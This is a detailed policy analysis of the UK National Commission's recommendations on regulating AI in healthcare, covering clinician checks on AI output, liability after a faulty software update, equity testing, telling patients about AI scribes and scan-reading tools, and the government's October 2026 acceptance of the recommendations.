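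Participants would probably not call the present arrangement robust oversight of every use. A light national scheme could improve it without requiring full approval for each scribe. Makers of exempt scribes could register their products, label each version, report serious errors and supply samples for checking. This would largely match what participants wanted, with few demands before a product goes into use and real supervision afterwards. The NHS could impose much of the scheme through its contracts, even if Parliament never changed the definition of a device.

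Contracts would not help with the general chatbots that many people consult at home, because no hospital buys them. Chatbot makers can avoid device law by not claiming a medical purpose, even when they know that many people ask the chatbots about symptoms. A definition based on foreseeable use could bring chatbots under the law, but a carelessly drafted one could also cover search engines and online encyclopedias. Workshop participants were discussing AI in health care, and they may not have meant their demand for oversight of all uses to include general chatbots. If they did, the proposals for monitoring and fines would leave a large part of that demand unmet.

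## Human oversight, responsibility and fair treatment compared with public priorities

A regulator can approve and monitor an AI tool, but hospitals and GP practices decide how their staff use it. The human oversight, clear responsibility and fair treatment that the public asked for therefore depend on the NHS as much as on the MHRA. The Commission shares all three aims. Its proposals are fairly detailed on responsibility but much vaguer on oversight and fairness.

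### Whether a person has to check the output

Workshop participants wanted people to oversee AI wherever the health service uses it, and the Commission's leaders agree in principle. Hughes, the deputy chair, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them.

However, HTN's detailed summary of the recommendations includes no general rule that a person must check AI output, and lists no uses that would require a check. Bone (2026), in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, reports that the Commission wants regulations to require standards or oversight for certain devices, but a regulator or an outside assessor could provide that oversight. The Commission seems to have left most decisions about checking to health care providers and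 professional standards.

A rule would come closer to what the public wants if it required a clinician to review any AI output that affects a patient's diagnosis, treatment or place in the queue, and let providers check a sample of the rest. Requiring a check every time would use up much of the time saved on routine letters, and a hospital could comply on paper by having a doctor click "approve". But without any rule, the hospitals with the fewest staff will have the strongest reason to drop the check.

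### Why a check can fail

In February and March 2026, the MHRA held online discussions with 117 people from 31 health care providers and professional organisations. Participants wanted AI to support clinical judgement, but doubted that keeping a clinician in charge would be enough to make it safe.

Participants worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong. They thought this was more likely when staff were short of time, and when a system seemed authoritative or had official backing. NHS approval of a tool could therefore make staff less watchful.

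How carefully doctors check AI results could make a large difference to how many errors they catch. For example, an X-ray tool might miss 20 of every 100 cancers, and a radiologist might find 80% of cancers when reading carefully. If their mistakes are unrelated, a radiologist who reads every image carefully will find about 16 of the 20 cancers that the tool missed. A radiologist with a long queue, who looks carefully at only one in ten of the images that the tool has cleared, will find one or two. In either case, the hospital could tell patients that a doctor checks every result. Support for AI rose in the Censuswide experiment when staff would check its decisions, but most respondents presumably imagined careful checks.

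Participants also feared that clinicians would lose skills. Trainees learn to read scans by reading many of them and finding out where they went wrong, so a trainee who always sees the software's answer first may never learn to read scans without it. Hospitals would then have fewer people who could catch the software's mistakes or take over if it failed.

A more accurate tool may make this problem worse. If a tool makes one error in every 500 outputs, a clinician who reviews 50 outputs a day will see an error about every ten working days, and staying alert for something so rare is hard.

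A clinician who spots an AI mistake may not challenge it. Participants thought less experienced staff would be especially reluctant to question AI if their workplace did not make it safe to speak up. They also found it unclear how clinicians should dispute a recommendation, and said overseeing AI adds to the mental and emotional strain of the job.

The Commission's response relies mainly on design, training and workplace culture. According to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Commission recommends that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment in real working conditions. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomed the recommendation. Such guidance might encourage manufacturers to hide a tool's answer until a radiologist has recorded a first opinion.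 The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) says that the recommendations could also strengthen training and give professionals better evidence about AI tools.

These measures would make good checks more likely, but hospitals would still need to find out whether their checks work. In February 2026, AI companies at a roundtable run by the trade body techUK suggested recording how clinicians interact with a tool, including how heavily they rely on it. If an audit shows that a tool is wrong in 2% of cases but staff accept 99.9% of its answers, they are catching at most one mistake in 20. Requiring hospitals to measure how many mistakes staff catch would protect patients better than requiring a signature.

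### Shared responsibility

Respondents to the Call for Evidence broadly agreed that responsibility for AI is unclear, but had no common view of who should bear it. Some emphasised the manufacturer's duty to keep a product safe after selling it, some the provider's duty to introduce it safely, and others the professional's duty to make the final decision about a patient.

The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model" in which, HTN reports, manufacturers, providers, professionals, regulators and other health bodies would each have distinct responsibilities. Each party could assume that another is dealing with a problem. After an update, for example, a manufacturer may expect hospitals to test the new version on their own scanners, while the hospitals expect the manufacturer to have done so.

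The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and health care providers to close such gaps by setting out the risk controls and regulatory commitments that each side takes on. It hopes this will stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without the support they need.

A contract can be much more specific than a law that covers every product. It could require two weeks' notice of an update, specify who will test it and on which scanners, and let the hospital go back to the previous version. But its terms will depend on each side's bargaining power. A large hospital trust can pay specialist lawyers, while a GP practice will probably accept the supplier's standard terms. If those terms limit the manufacturer's liability to £50,000 and a patient wins £300,000 from the NHS because of faulty software, the NHS may have to pay the other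 £250,000. National standard terms would protect small providers better than separate negotiations.

Providers would also get an AI readiness toolbox, developed by the Department of Health and Social Care and the other UK nations' health departments. It would help them judge whether they are ready to use a particular product, what risk controls they need and who should be in charge. Providers would contribute their own methods and in return could use a shared collection of emerging practice. This should save hospitals from each discovering the same problems.

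The toolbox's weakness is that providers would assess themselves. The Commission criticises a system in which manufacturers declare their own products low-risk, but hospitals have similar reasons to rate themselves generously, especially if being rated ready gives them early access to new models. A hospital that has paid for software will not want to conclude that it is not ready to use it. Outside checks on a sample of these assessments would make them more credible, at least for high-risk tools.

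### Why clinicians expect to take the blame

Participants at the techUK roundtable warned that health professionals could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for errors that software and the wider system helped to cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, hosted a second roundtable in March 2026. The 18 organisations that took part, including law firms, medical defence unions, regulators and NHS representative bodies, reached a similar conclusion.

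Participants said liability often falls on clinicians because they formally make the decision, even though they have little influence over a tool's design or the conditions in which they use it. Manufacturers can reinforce this by describing a product as "decision support", and contracts vary in how they divide the risk. Clinicians may also have little information about a tool's performance or recent updates. Participants thought clinicians, and by extension the NHS, could end up bearing most of the financial risk.

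An NHS employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence, so the clinicians it employs don't usually pay damages themselves. They may still face a complaint, a disciplinary process or an investigation by a professional regulator. The professional bodies similarly distinguished accountability for a decision from legal liability for the harm.

AI can also leave clinicians open to criticism whichever way they decide. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may seem not to have checked it, and one who wrongly overrules the software may seem to have ignored good evidence. A worried doctor would sensibly order more tests or avoid the tool, and either would reduce the tool's benefit to patients.

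The Commission accepts that this is a problem. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, welcomed the Commission's view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. The public may not readily agree, since Focaldata's respondents were more likely to blame the professional than to blame anyone else for a problem missed on a scan.

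### A missed cancer after a software update

A hypothetical case shows what the proposals would change. A manufacturer updates its AI tool for reading X-rays without testing the new version on images from one older type of scanner. On those images, the new version is worse at finding small tumours. A hospital that uses this type of scanner installs the update without doing its own checks.

In April, the tool clears a patient's X-ray. A radiologist near the end of a long shift looks at it briefly and agrees. The patient learns of the cancer the following January, when treatment is much less likely to work.

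| | Who answers now | What the proposals would change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | May face an investigation by the hospital or a professional regulator | Clearer duties, and better evidence of what the radiologist could have known |
| Hospital | Liable for its staff's negligence, and for its own if it installed the update carelessly | Must also carry out the risk controls in its contract |
| Manufacturer | Liable if the patient can prove negligence, and possibly under product liability law | Clearer duties to the hospital, and possible fines for breaking device law |

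At present, the patient would probably sue the hospital for negligence. The patient would have to show that the hospital's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the claim would have a good chance of succeeding. If it did succeed, the hospital would pay the damages and could try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer.

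The patient has a weaker claim if the tumour was so faint that competent radiologists often miss ones like it. The claim would then have to rely on how the hospital handled the update or on the manufacturer's conduct, and the patient may not know that AI was involved. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is unclear whether this covers software supplied on its own. Participants at the Ada Lovelace roundtable added that courts have decided few cases about AI, and that a tool's workings can make it hard to link an injury to a fault.

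Causation would be particularly hard to prove after an update. Suppose the old version found 85 of every 100 tumours of a given type and the new version finds 75. The old version would have missed 15 anyway, so the update accounts for ten of the 25 that the new version misses. On those figures alone, there is only a 40% chance that the update caused any one patient's missed diagnosis. Each of the 25 patients could therefore fail to prove their case, even though the update had harmed ten of them.

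The hospital could often settle the question by running the patient's X-ray through the old version, but only if somebody had kept that version and recorded which one was in use. The Commission's proposal for version control could therefore help patients prove a claim as well as help regulators find faults.

The contract could also help by showing who had agreed to test the update on the older scanner. If the manufacturer had, the hospital could recover its costs more easily, but the patient's own rights against the manufacturer would hardly change. Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

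HTN quotes the Commission's recommendation that the Department of Health and Social Care convene health organisations from across the UK to work towards redress for patients who receive "a standard of care that falls below what is reasonably expected". According to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the government has committed to improving access to redress in such cases.

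This promised joint work may or may not lead to a new way of getting compensation. The wording also resembles the existing test for negligence, so if the tumour was very faint and both the hospital and the manufacturer had taken reasonable care over the update, the patient might still receive nothing. A scheme that paid without proof of fault would cover this patient, but it would cost more, and manufacturers would have less reason to be careful unless they helped to fund it.

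### Where the law stands

Liability was part of the Commission's job from the beginning. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists the management and distribution of legal liability within the Commission's scope.

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents to the Call for Evidence considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or thought it had significant gaps. The respondents were self-selected, but patients, professionals and companies agreed even though their interests in a lawsuit would differ.

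The companies at the techUK roundtable preferred clearer guidance on where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins, while Medical Protection wants changes to the law. Each has an interest in its own answer, since new legislation could expose companies to more claims and relieve the doctors whom Medical Protection defends. Guidance on when doctors can reasonably rely on AI would be useful and fairly quick to produce, but it could not give injured patients a right to compensation that the law does not already provide.

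The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has been preparing a legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI, which the law firm Browne Jacobson described in September 2026 as due shortly. The statement can explain how existing law probably applies, but it cannot change the law. The taskforce is a group of legal experts chaired by the Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. It had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient cannot sue the software and must find a person or organisation to hold liable.

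On the day the Commission reported, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance to help NHS organisations understand how the schemes that cover their liabilities apply to AI. The MHRA has also been discussing professional liability since June with regulators, defence organisations and legal experts. Its partners are the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, and a research centre that Denniston directs.

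### Fair treatment as part of safety

The workshop participants set out the principle that no group of patients should get worse care because of AI. The Commission's leaders, in the foreword that the MHRA published, set the more ambitious aim of using AI to reduce inequality, and they ask readers to consider every recommendation in that light.

HTN reports that the Commission treats health equity as a critical aspect of safety and performance. The professional bodies had also described biased tools as a danger to patients. Under this approach, an assessor could refuse to certify a tool that works badly for one group, and the manufacturer could have to report a decline in that group's results like any other fault. Manufacturers may leave fairness until later if it is treated as a separate ethical goal.

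Much depends on the evidence manufacturers must supply, but HTN's summary gives no specific requirements. The MHRA will probably have to set them in guidance. Manufacturers would at least need to report results separately for the groups most at risk.

The MHRA would also have to decide how large a difference counts as worse care, because no study can prove that two detection rates are exactly equal. Suppose a radiologist and a tool each find 80% of cancers in one group of patients. A study would need about 125 cancers from that group to have a good chance of ruling out a shortfall of more than ten percentage points, and about 500 to have the same chance of ruling out one of more than five. If one X-ray in 100 shows a cancer, 500 cancers would require about 50,000 X-rays from that group.

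Few manufacturers could collect so many images from a small minority before launch. A more realistic rule would require them to provide a rough test before approval and a precise one by a set deadline afterwards, using results from many hospitals. Patients in the group would face some risk in the meantime, so hospitals would need to check the tool's results for them more closely.

Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If a manufacturer tests a fair tool on 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is about a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to get different results. A manufacturer could also try many ways of dividing patients until one made its product look fair. The MHRA could limit both problems by having manufacturers name the groups in advance and repeat any worrying test on new data.

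Even a tool that works equally well for everyone can widen inequality if only some hospitals have it. The professional bodies warned about uneven adoption, and the Commission's plans could contribute to it. Staged authorisation would start in the hospitals that are most ready for AI, so their patients would benefit first. The readiness toolbox might narrow this gap by passing on what those hospitals learn, but struggling hospitals may also need money and staff to act on the advice.

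### People who cannot or will not use digital services

Carers in the National Voices focus groups wanted people who struggle with digital access to have other ways to reach services. HTN's summary of the recommendations includes user-centred design but mentions no duty on providers to keep a telephone line, a reception desk or face-to-face appointments. The MHRA says the government has committed in general terms to sharing the benefits of AI fairly, including with underserved groups.

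Better design can help people who find a system confusing, but it does little for those who have no internet access or who refuse to describe their symptoms to a machine. The Equality Act 2010 already requires services in England, Scotland and Wales to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a GP practice might have to let a patient with a learning disability book through a receptionist. Someone who could use the system but prefers not to has much less protection.

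Alternatives also have to work well. For example, a practice might receive 200 requests a day and introduce an AI booking system that handles 160 of them. The other 40 patients telephone, and many of them are older, disabled or not fluent in English, so their calls take ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total. If the practice keeps only one receptionist on the phones, callers will face long queues at busy times and some will give up.

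The booking system could pass every test of accuracy and fairness while this happened, because its records would not include the people who gave up on the telephone. The practice would have to compare the patients who get appointments with everyone on its patient list to find them. Device law is a poor way to make practices do this, but the NHS could require it in practices' contracts.

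## Telling patients when AI is used

Patients can only question an AI tool, watch for its mistakes or ask for care without it if they know it is being used. Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said in September that patients want to know when the health service uses AI, and that the recommendations deliver "exactly" what patients asked for. The recommendations go some way towards making sure patients are told about AI, but they seem to offer much less to patients who then want to refuse it.

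### The expectation to be informed

In its September press release, the MHRA calls the proposal a "new expectation to be informed". It also describes the Commission's approach as proportionate, which implies that patients would be told more about some uses of AI than others. The MHRA does not say there which uses these are or who should tell patients. HTN reports that the Commission wants a "system approach" to transparency about AI in care pathways (the steps that take a patient from referral to treatment), which suggests that several organisations would share responsibility for telling patients.

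An expectation is weaker than a right, and the Commission's recommendation does not by itself oblige anyone to tell a patient anything. Its force will depend on who adopts it:

- Parliament could create a legal duty, which patients might be able to enforce.
- The NHS could put the expectation into its contracts with hospitals and GP practices. A breach would then be mainly a matter between the NHS and the provider.
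- Professional regulators could add it to the standards for doctors and nurses. That would make individual clinicians answerable, including some who do not know which tools their hospital runs.

Existing law partly covers what patients must be told about the use of AI. Data protection law requires NHS organisations to explain how they use personal data, but they can often meet this requirement with a privacy notice that few patients read. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. It is unclear whether the use of AI would ever count as material in this sense.

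### Knowing, understanding, reaching a person and refusing

People who ask for transparency about AI may want any of four things. The table compares what patients can already expect with what the Commission proposes, according to the MHRA and HTN.

| What people ask for | The Commission's proposals | The position now |
|---|---|---|
| To know that AI is in use | The expectation to be informed | Privacy notices, and NHS guidance on some tools |
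| To understand what it does | Clearer information, and a public search for safety records | Depends on the clinician |
| To reach a person | No specific entitlement in either account | A right to human review of some fully automated decisions |
| To refuse | No right to refuse in either account | A right to refuse a test or treatment, but no general right to choose the software |

The Commission's leaders write in their foreword that patients and carers consistently stressed human connection, so they had heard the request to reach a person. The existing right to human review covers only significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. It would not help a patient whose doctor had glanced at the AI's answer and approved it, and it is little use to someone who wants to talk to a receptionist.

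There is a similar gap when patients want to refuse the use of AI. Patients in England can use the national data opt-out to stop the NHS using their confidential information for research and planning, but the opt-out does not apply to information used for their own care. A patient who has opted out could easily believe, wrongly, that no AI tool will process their records.

Healthwatch found that 63% of people would be more comfortable with AI scribes if they knew how the NHS would use their data, and 58% would be if they had information about the technology and its role in their care. For each kind of information, about a third said it would make no difference, so explaining AI to these people is no substitute for giving them a choice about its use.

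### An AI scribe in a GP consultation

Disclosure is easiest with an AI scribe, because the patient is in the room when the software starts. NHS guidance quoted by Healthwatch says that professionals using a scribe "should tell you at the beginning of the session". They do not need the patient's opt-in consent, because the scribe supports that patient's direct care.

Most people want more than a notice. In Healthwatch's research, 81% wanted staff to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent, and another 11% wanted only the option to opt out. Some patients had not even had the notice. Two said they felt violated. One had learned by chance, days later, that the surgery was using AI, and the other found that the practice had explained the opt-out on its website but had not mentioned it in the appointment.

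If asking a patient's permission to use an AI scribe takes 15 seconds, a GP who sees 30 patients a day would need seven and a half minutes to ask them all, which a useful scribe should more than save. If a patient refuses, the GP can type the notes as before.

The content of the GP's explanation matters more than its length. One person told Healthwatch that their father had expected a conversation with another doctor and had not realised that a device would be listening. The GP could say that a computer program will listen and draft the notes, that the GP will check them, and that the patient can have the program switched off. If the program also drafts letters, the GP should mention that too, because fewer people are comfortable with AI writing letters (37%) than with AI recording, transcribing and summarising (45%).

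Asking once at the start may still not be enough. During a routine health check, 48% of people would be comfortable with a scribe, but only 23% would be if they were talking about domestic abuse. A patient who agreed to the scribe for a blood pressure check may want to raise something more private, and may keep quiet instead of asking the GP to turn it off. Healthwatch recommends that services tell patients about scribes when they book, and that professionals respect requests to switch them off for sensitive topics. GPs could also offer to switch the scribe off when the conversation turns to one of these topics, so that the patient doesn't have to ask.

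The expectation that patients be told when AI is used would strengthen the current guidance on notice. It would not necessarily give them a way to have the AI turned off, which probably matters most here.

### AI that reads a scan

With a scan, it is much less obvious who should tell the patient. A GP refers the patient, a radiographer takes the images, and software and a radiologist may read them hours later. The GP probably doesn't know which software the hospital uses. The radiographer may know, but a patient who is told while lying in the scanner has little time to think.

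The appointment letter is a more practical place. A sentence saying that software "may" help staff to read the scan would meet a weak version of the expectation, but the patient would still not know whether it did. The hospital could add a line to the results saying which tool it used and what the tool did. That second part is important, because "AI was involved" could describe three very different arrangements:

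- The radiologist reads the scan first and then uses the software as a second check.
- The software decides which scans the radiologist reads first.
- The software clears the scan and no radiologist looks at it.

Most patients would presumably want to know in advance about the last of these, and the surveys suggest that many would object to it.

The effect of letting patients refuse AI also depends on how the hospital uses it. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and 5% of patients refuse AI. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, the refusals add no reading time, but those patients lose a second check that might catch a cancer the radiologist missed, and staff ought to tell them so. If the software normally clears most images alone, the radiologist has up to 50 more to read. At three minutes each, that would take up to two and a half hours a week, which a short-staffed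 department would notice but could probably manage. If 30% of patients refused, it would take up to 15 hours.

In an emergency such as a stroke, the hospital should tell the patient or family afterwards that it used AI. Stroke units use AI to analyse brain scans when minutes matter and the patient may be unable to speak, so asking first would be dangerous.

### Every time, or in proportion

The best argument for telling patients every time AI is used is that secrecy does lasting damage when they find out. Healthwatch's stories are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how strongly people can react to software that may have worked well. Patients who know about a tool can also catch errors that staff miss. One person who contacted Healthwatch, a health professional, spotted a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. Patients who never learn that AI was involved can hardly complain about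 it or seek redress.

A universal rule is also harder to evade. If each hospital decides what is proportionate, those that find refusals inconvenient will have a reason to disclose less. In its response to the Call for Evidence, Healthwatch Birmingham and Solihull (2026), which represents local patients, asked for national consistency in how services tell patients about AI.

The case for proportionate disclosure gets stronger as AI spreads. Within a few years, a patient who arrives at hospital with chest pain might encounter AI in the triage system, the heart tracing, the scanner's image processing, the software that reads the scan, the doctor's notes and the discharge letter. If each use required a notice, the patient would get six in a day while frightened and in pain. People would probably learn to ignore them, as they do with cookie banners, and miss the one that mattered. Doctors have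 also used automated aids for decades without telling patients. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of automatic electrocardiogram readers, which few doctors would think to mention.

HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that in the Call for Evidence, the public wanted involvement, consent and clarity about AI's role, while professionals wanted explanation to be proportionate.

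The rest of the Commission's framework is proportionate to clinical risk. If disclosure followed clinical risk alone, patients would be told least about note-taking tools, which are among the tools they mind most. People were about as keen to be able to opt out of a note-taking tool as of one that sets their place in the queue.

A reasonable compromise would be to record every use and speak to the patient about some of them. Software can add a line to the patient's record each time it runs, which takes no staff time and lets curious patients look it up or ask for a printout. Staff would tell the patient in person when a tool listens to them, replaces a human check, or substantially affects their diagnosis, treatment or wait. A national list of those uses would stop each hospital from deciding for itself which ones to mention. This approach would fit the Commission's word "proportionate",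 but the word is vague enough that a poster in the waiting room would also fit.

### A public search for safety information

The Commission also wants the public to be able to search easily for safety information on specific AI devices, including adverse incidents. According to the MHRA, this would build on tools such as its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles. Each profile covers one medicine's active ingredient and shows the suspected side effects that patients and professionals have reported through the Yellow Card scheme. Users can break the reports down by details such as the patient's age and sex.

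A profile is a list of suspicions. A report does not prove that the medicine caused the problem, and, as with all Yellow Card data, the number of reports cannot show how common the problem is. A search for AI devices would have the same weakness. Here are two invented scan-reading tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 40 | 10 |
| Scans read | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 scans | 2 | 10 |

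Tool B has five times as many incident reports per scan as Tool A, but someone who saw only the total number of incidents would think Tool A was four times as dangerous. Even the per-scan comparison could be unfair if the hospitals using Tool B are better at reporting incidents.

The MHRA could do better for AI than it does for medicines, because manufacturers could supply the number of times their software is used. Software can count every scan it reads, while nobody counts every tablet that people swallow at home. The MHRA would also need to explain changes in incident numbers over time. Marshall (2026) reports in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* that the MHRA plans to simplify Yellow Card reporting. If that works, the number of reported incidents will rise even if the devices are no more dangerous.

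Patients would need to know a product's name, and ideally its version, to search for it, so it would not be enough for a hospital to say only that it uses AI. If the search covers only medical devices, it will leave out the many AI scribes that fall outside device law. A worried patient who finds no entry for their GP's scribe might assume that no problems have been reported with it.

People who want a plain explanation probably want to know what the tool does, who checks it, how often it is wrong and whether it works for people like them. A list of incidents would probably tell them little of this. A one-page summary of each device could answer these questions, with the incident data underneath for anyone who wants it. The Commission published an Easy Read version of its own report, and the MHRA could ask for Easy Read versions of these summaries too. It could also offer them on paper for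 people who are not online.

Without such summaries, the main users would probably be journalists, researchers, patient groups and the hospital staff who buy software. This would still be useful, because a patient group that notices a cluster of reports can warn thousands of people who will never search for the reports themselves.

### Giving patients a say

The recommendations also cover patient and public engagement, and the MHRA says they could strengthen patients' opportunities to raise concerns and "have a say in how AI is used in healthcare". HSSIB also wants patients to have easy ways to raise concerns and clear information about how services use AI.

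Giving patients a say could mean a seat on a committee or real influence over decisions, such as which uses of AI staff must mention. The workshops did not settle which uses those should be, and patients are well placed to help decide. They could also test the wording of notices before hospitals adopt them, which might have caught the misunderstanding about the second doctor.

Healthwatch Birmingham and Solihull made a more ambitious request: that monitoring after approval should continuously collect patients' feedback as well as safety incidents. For example, a patient might not mention domestic abuse because an AI scribe is listening. The software has worked as its maker intended, so there may be no adverse incident to report and nothing for a public search to find. The GP will not know about the omission unless somebody asks patients what they left out.

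## The government's acceptance and what delivery depends on

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, 26 days after the Commission published them. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), a 42-page policy paper, sets delivery priorities and gives initial steps for every recommendation. According to the MHRA's press release of the same day, the government will publish a roadmap by spring 2027 with timelines and responsibilities for all 44, followed by regular progress updates.

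Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said the government was already "setting out a clear plan and oversight structure" (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). That seems a little generous, since the full list of who does what is still to come. The MHRA's first steps are fairly clear, but those of the NHS and the health departments are much less so.

### What acceptance commits the government to

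Some of the recommendations are easy to accept because they require little. The Commission says the MHRA "should consider" regulating software according to its functions, so the MHRA could fulfil the recommendation by considering the idea and rejecting it. The Department of Health and Social Care could convene health organisations to discuss redress, as the Commission asks, without any patient receiving compensation. The recommendation on version control has a result that can be checked, which is whether hospitals can identify the software they are running.

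The number of accepted recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how much will change. If a progress update counted 30 of the 44 as complete, most of those 30 might be reviews and meetings. More useful measures would be how many products had moved out of Class I, or how long it takes for news of a fault found in one hospital to reach the others that use the same tool.

The MHRA is careful about this in its explainers for patients, professionals, providers and industry, which it published on the day of the response. It says they set out what the recommendations "could mean in practice".

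The government's acceptance still matters because the Commission had no legal powers. Ministers could have rejected the expensive recommendations or accepted them only "in principle", as governments often do to keep their options open. They will find it harder to quietly drop a recommendation they have accepted in full. But agreeing to change the system was probably easier than delivering the changes will be, since few people were defending the present rules. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Call for Evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety. The respondents were self-selected, but they included the companies that the rules constrain.

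### Which public priorities have dates

The table sorts the first steps in the MHRA's press release by the public priority that each mainly serves.

| Public priority | First step | Date in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after approval | Test ways to monitor devices in the third phase of the AI Airlock | Applications opened on 6 October 2026; selection of the first companies in November |
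| Tools that stay accurate after updates | Draft guidance on managing changes to devices | By December 2026 |
| Stricter rules for riskier tools | Consultation on which software is a device and how to classify it | 2027 |
| Speed, once accuracy and oversight are assured | Explore staged authorisation | None |
| Knowing when AI is in use | Keep patients informed | None |
| No worse care for any group | Share the benefits of AI fairly, including with underserved groups | None |
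| Accountability when care goes wrong | Improve access to redress | None |
| A person overseeing AI | No separate step | None |

The earliest action is on monitoring, which matches what the public wants. Workshop participants clearly asked for it, as did every main group in the Call for Evidence.

The last row is the most surprising, because the best-supported finding in all the research is that people want a human professional to stay in charge. James Frith, the Health Innovation Minister, said in the press release that the government wants AI to be "properly overseen", but that could mean a regulator's oversight of a product as easily as a doctor's check of its output. Some of the 44 recommendations, such as guidance on how people use equipment in practice, should help staff to check AI better, but none of the headline steps would require them to check it.

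The MHRA can meet most of the commitments that have dates itself, since it runs the Airlock, writes the guidance and launches the consultation. The undated commitments depend on hospitals, professional regulators and several health departments, and the government says only that it will work with partners on redress, fairness and patient engagement. These commitments may lack dates because they are hard to arrange rather than because ministers care little about them, and it is reasonable to start with the work the MHRA can do itself.

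Commitments without dates could get less staff time and money when both are short. The uneven start will matter little if the roadmap gives fairness and redress a responsible organisation and a deadline. If it again promises only to work with partners, patients would have good reason to think these priorities had slipped.

Staged authorisation also has no date, but the public has less reason to regret this because it is the most likely of the Commission's main proposals to put speed ahead of proof. A government that shared the public's priorities would take its time designing it.

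### Law, consultation and money

Even the steps with set dates are only first steps. The guidance due in December will be a draft, which the MHRA will presumably revise before manufacturers can rely on it. The MHRA can use guidance to explain how it will treat planned updates, but not to change the 2002 regulations, which do not yet formally provide for them.

A new definition of a medical device, or new risk classes, would mean amending those regulations. After the 2027 consultation, officials would have to analyse the replies and draft the changes, Parliament would have to approve them, and manufacturers would need time to adapt. The government consulted on stronger surveillance duties for device makers in autumn 2021, but the duties did not take effect until June 2025. At the same pace, rules consulted on in 2027 would take effect in 2030 or 2031.

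The process could go faster this time because the Commission has done some of the preparatory work. But many AI scribes will probably stay outside medical device law for several more years, while far more clinicians start using them. That strengthens the case for using NHS contracts in the meantime.

The recommendations also differ in cost. Telling patients about AI is cheap, at least for tools that a clinician switches on in front of them. Larger fines probably need legislation but not much money. Compensation without proof of fault would need both legislation and money, and the Treasury tends to resist that kind of commitment. The only funding among the announced first steps is for the AI Airlock.

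### Steps since October

In October, the MHRA adopted a strategy that runs to 2030. *MHRA announces strategy to streamline regulation in the AI era*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the strategy's aims as keeping regulation centred on patients and bringing safe, effective treatments to them more quickly. A government release of 19 October 2026, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026*, lists the parts that concern AI. The MHRA plans a Centre for AI and Digital Health, better data on devices and better ways to trace them. It also has new partnerships with NHS London and with Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, a large hospital group.

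Better tracing would support the Commission's proposal for version control. The centre could matter even more if it pooled results from many hospitals to detect rare errors, but it is not yet clear whether it will.

The strategy would also expand "reliance and recognition" routes, through which the MHRA uses decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. This would save companies from repeating tests and bring some tools to British patients sooner. But workshop participants wanted a tool to perform as well as the relevant clinician in a real-world setting, and the FDA clears many devices because they are similar to an earlier device. An American clearance also cannot show that a tool works on British scanners and patients. The MHRA could still meet the public's standard if it accepted only some American decisions and asked for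 local evidence after launch.

Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said in the October release that the UK is "moving from policy into practice". So far that is true mainly of the Airlock. As of early December 2026, the MHRA does not appear to have published the draft guidance on updates, although its deadline arguably runs to the end of the month.

### Four health services

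The government promises a "coordinated, UK-wide approach to implementation". It can change device law for all of Great Britain, but England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each run their own health service. Ministers in London can write a duty to monitor AI, or to tell patients about it, into the contracts of English hospitals but not Scottish ones. Patients in Newcastle and Glasgow could therefore have their scans read by the same tool, under the same device law, but differ in how likely they are to be told about it.

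EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland, which further complicates delivery. A manufacturer might update its X-ray software under a plan agreed with the MHRA, while EU rules require a fresh assessment of the same change. Hospitals in Leeds could then install the update at once, but a hospital in Belfast would have to keep the old version for some months. In the meantime, patients in Belfast would be at greater risk if the update corrected a fault, and safer if it introduced one. Anyone monitoring the tool across the UK would also have to separate the results of the two versions.

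Coordination therefore mostly means four governments agreeing to do similar things at similar times. The readiness toolbox is a promising place to start, since the Commission wants all four health departments to develop it together. Both regional partnerships that the MHRA has named are in England.

### How others responded

Most of the organisations that commented were pleased. Denniston told Healthcare Today that the response showed the government had listened to patients, clinicians and the public as well as to the Commission. Hughes welcomed the commitments to monitoring, patient involvement and "clear routes to redress", though the government promised only to improve access to redress.

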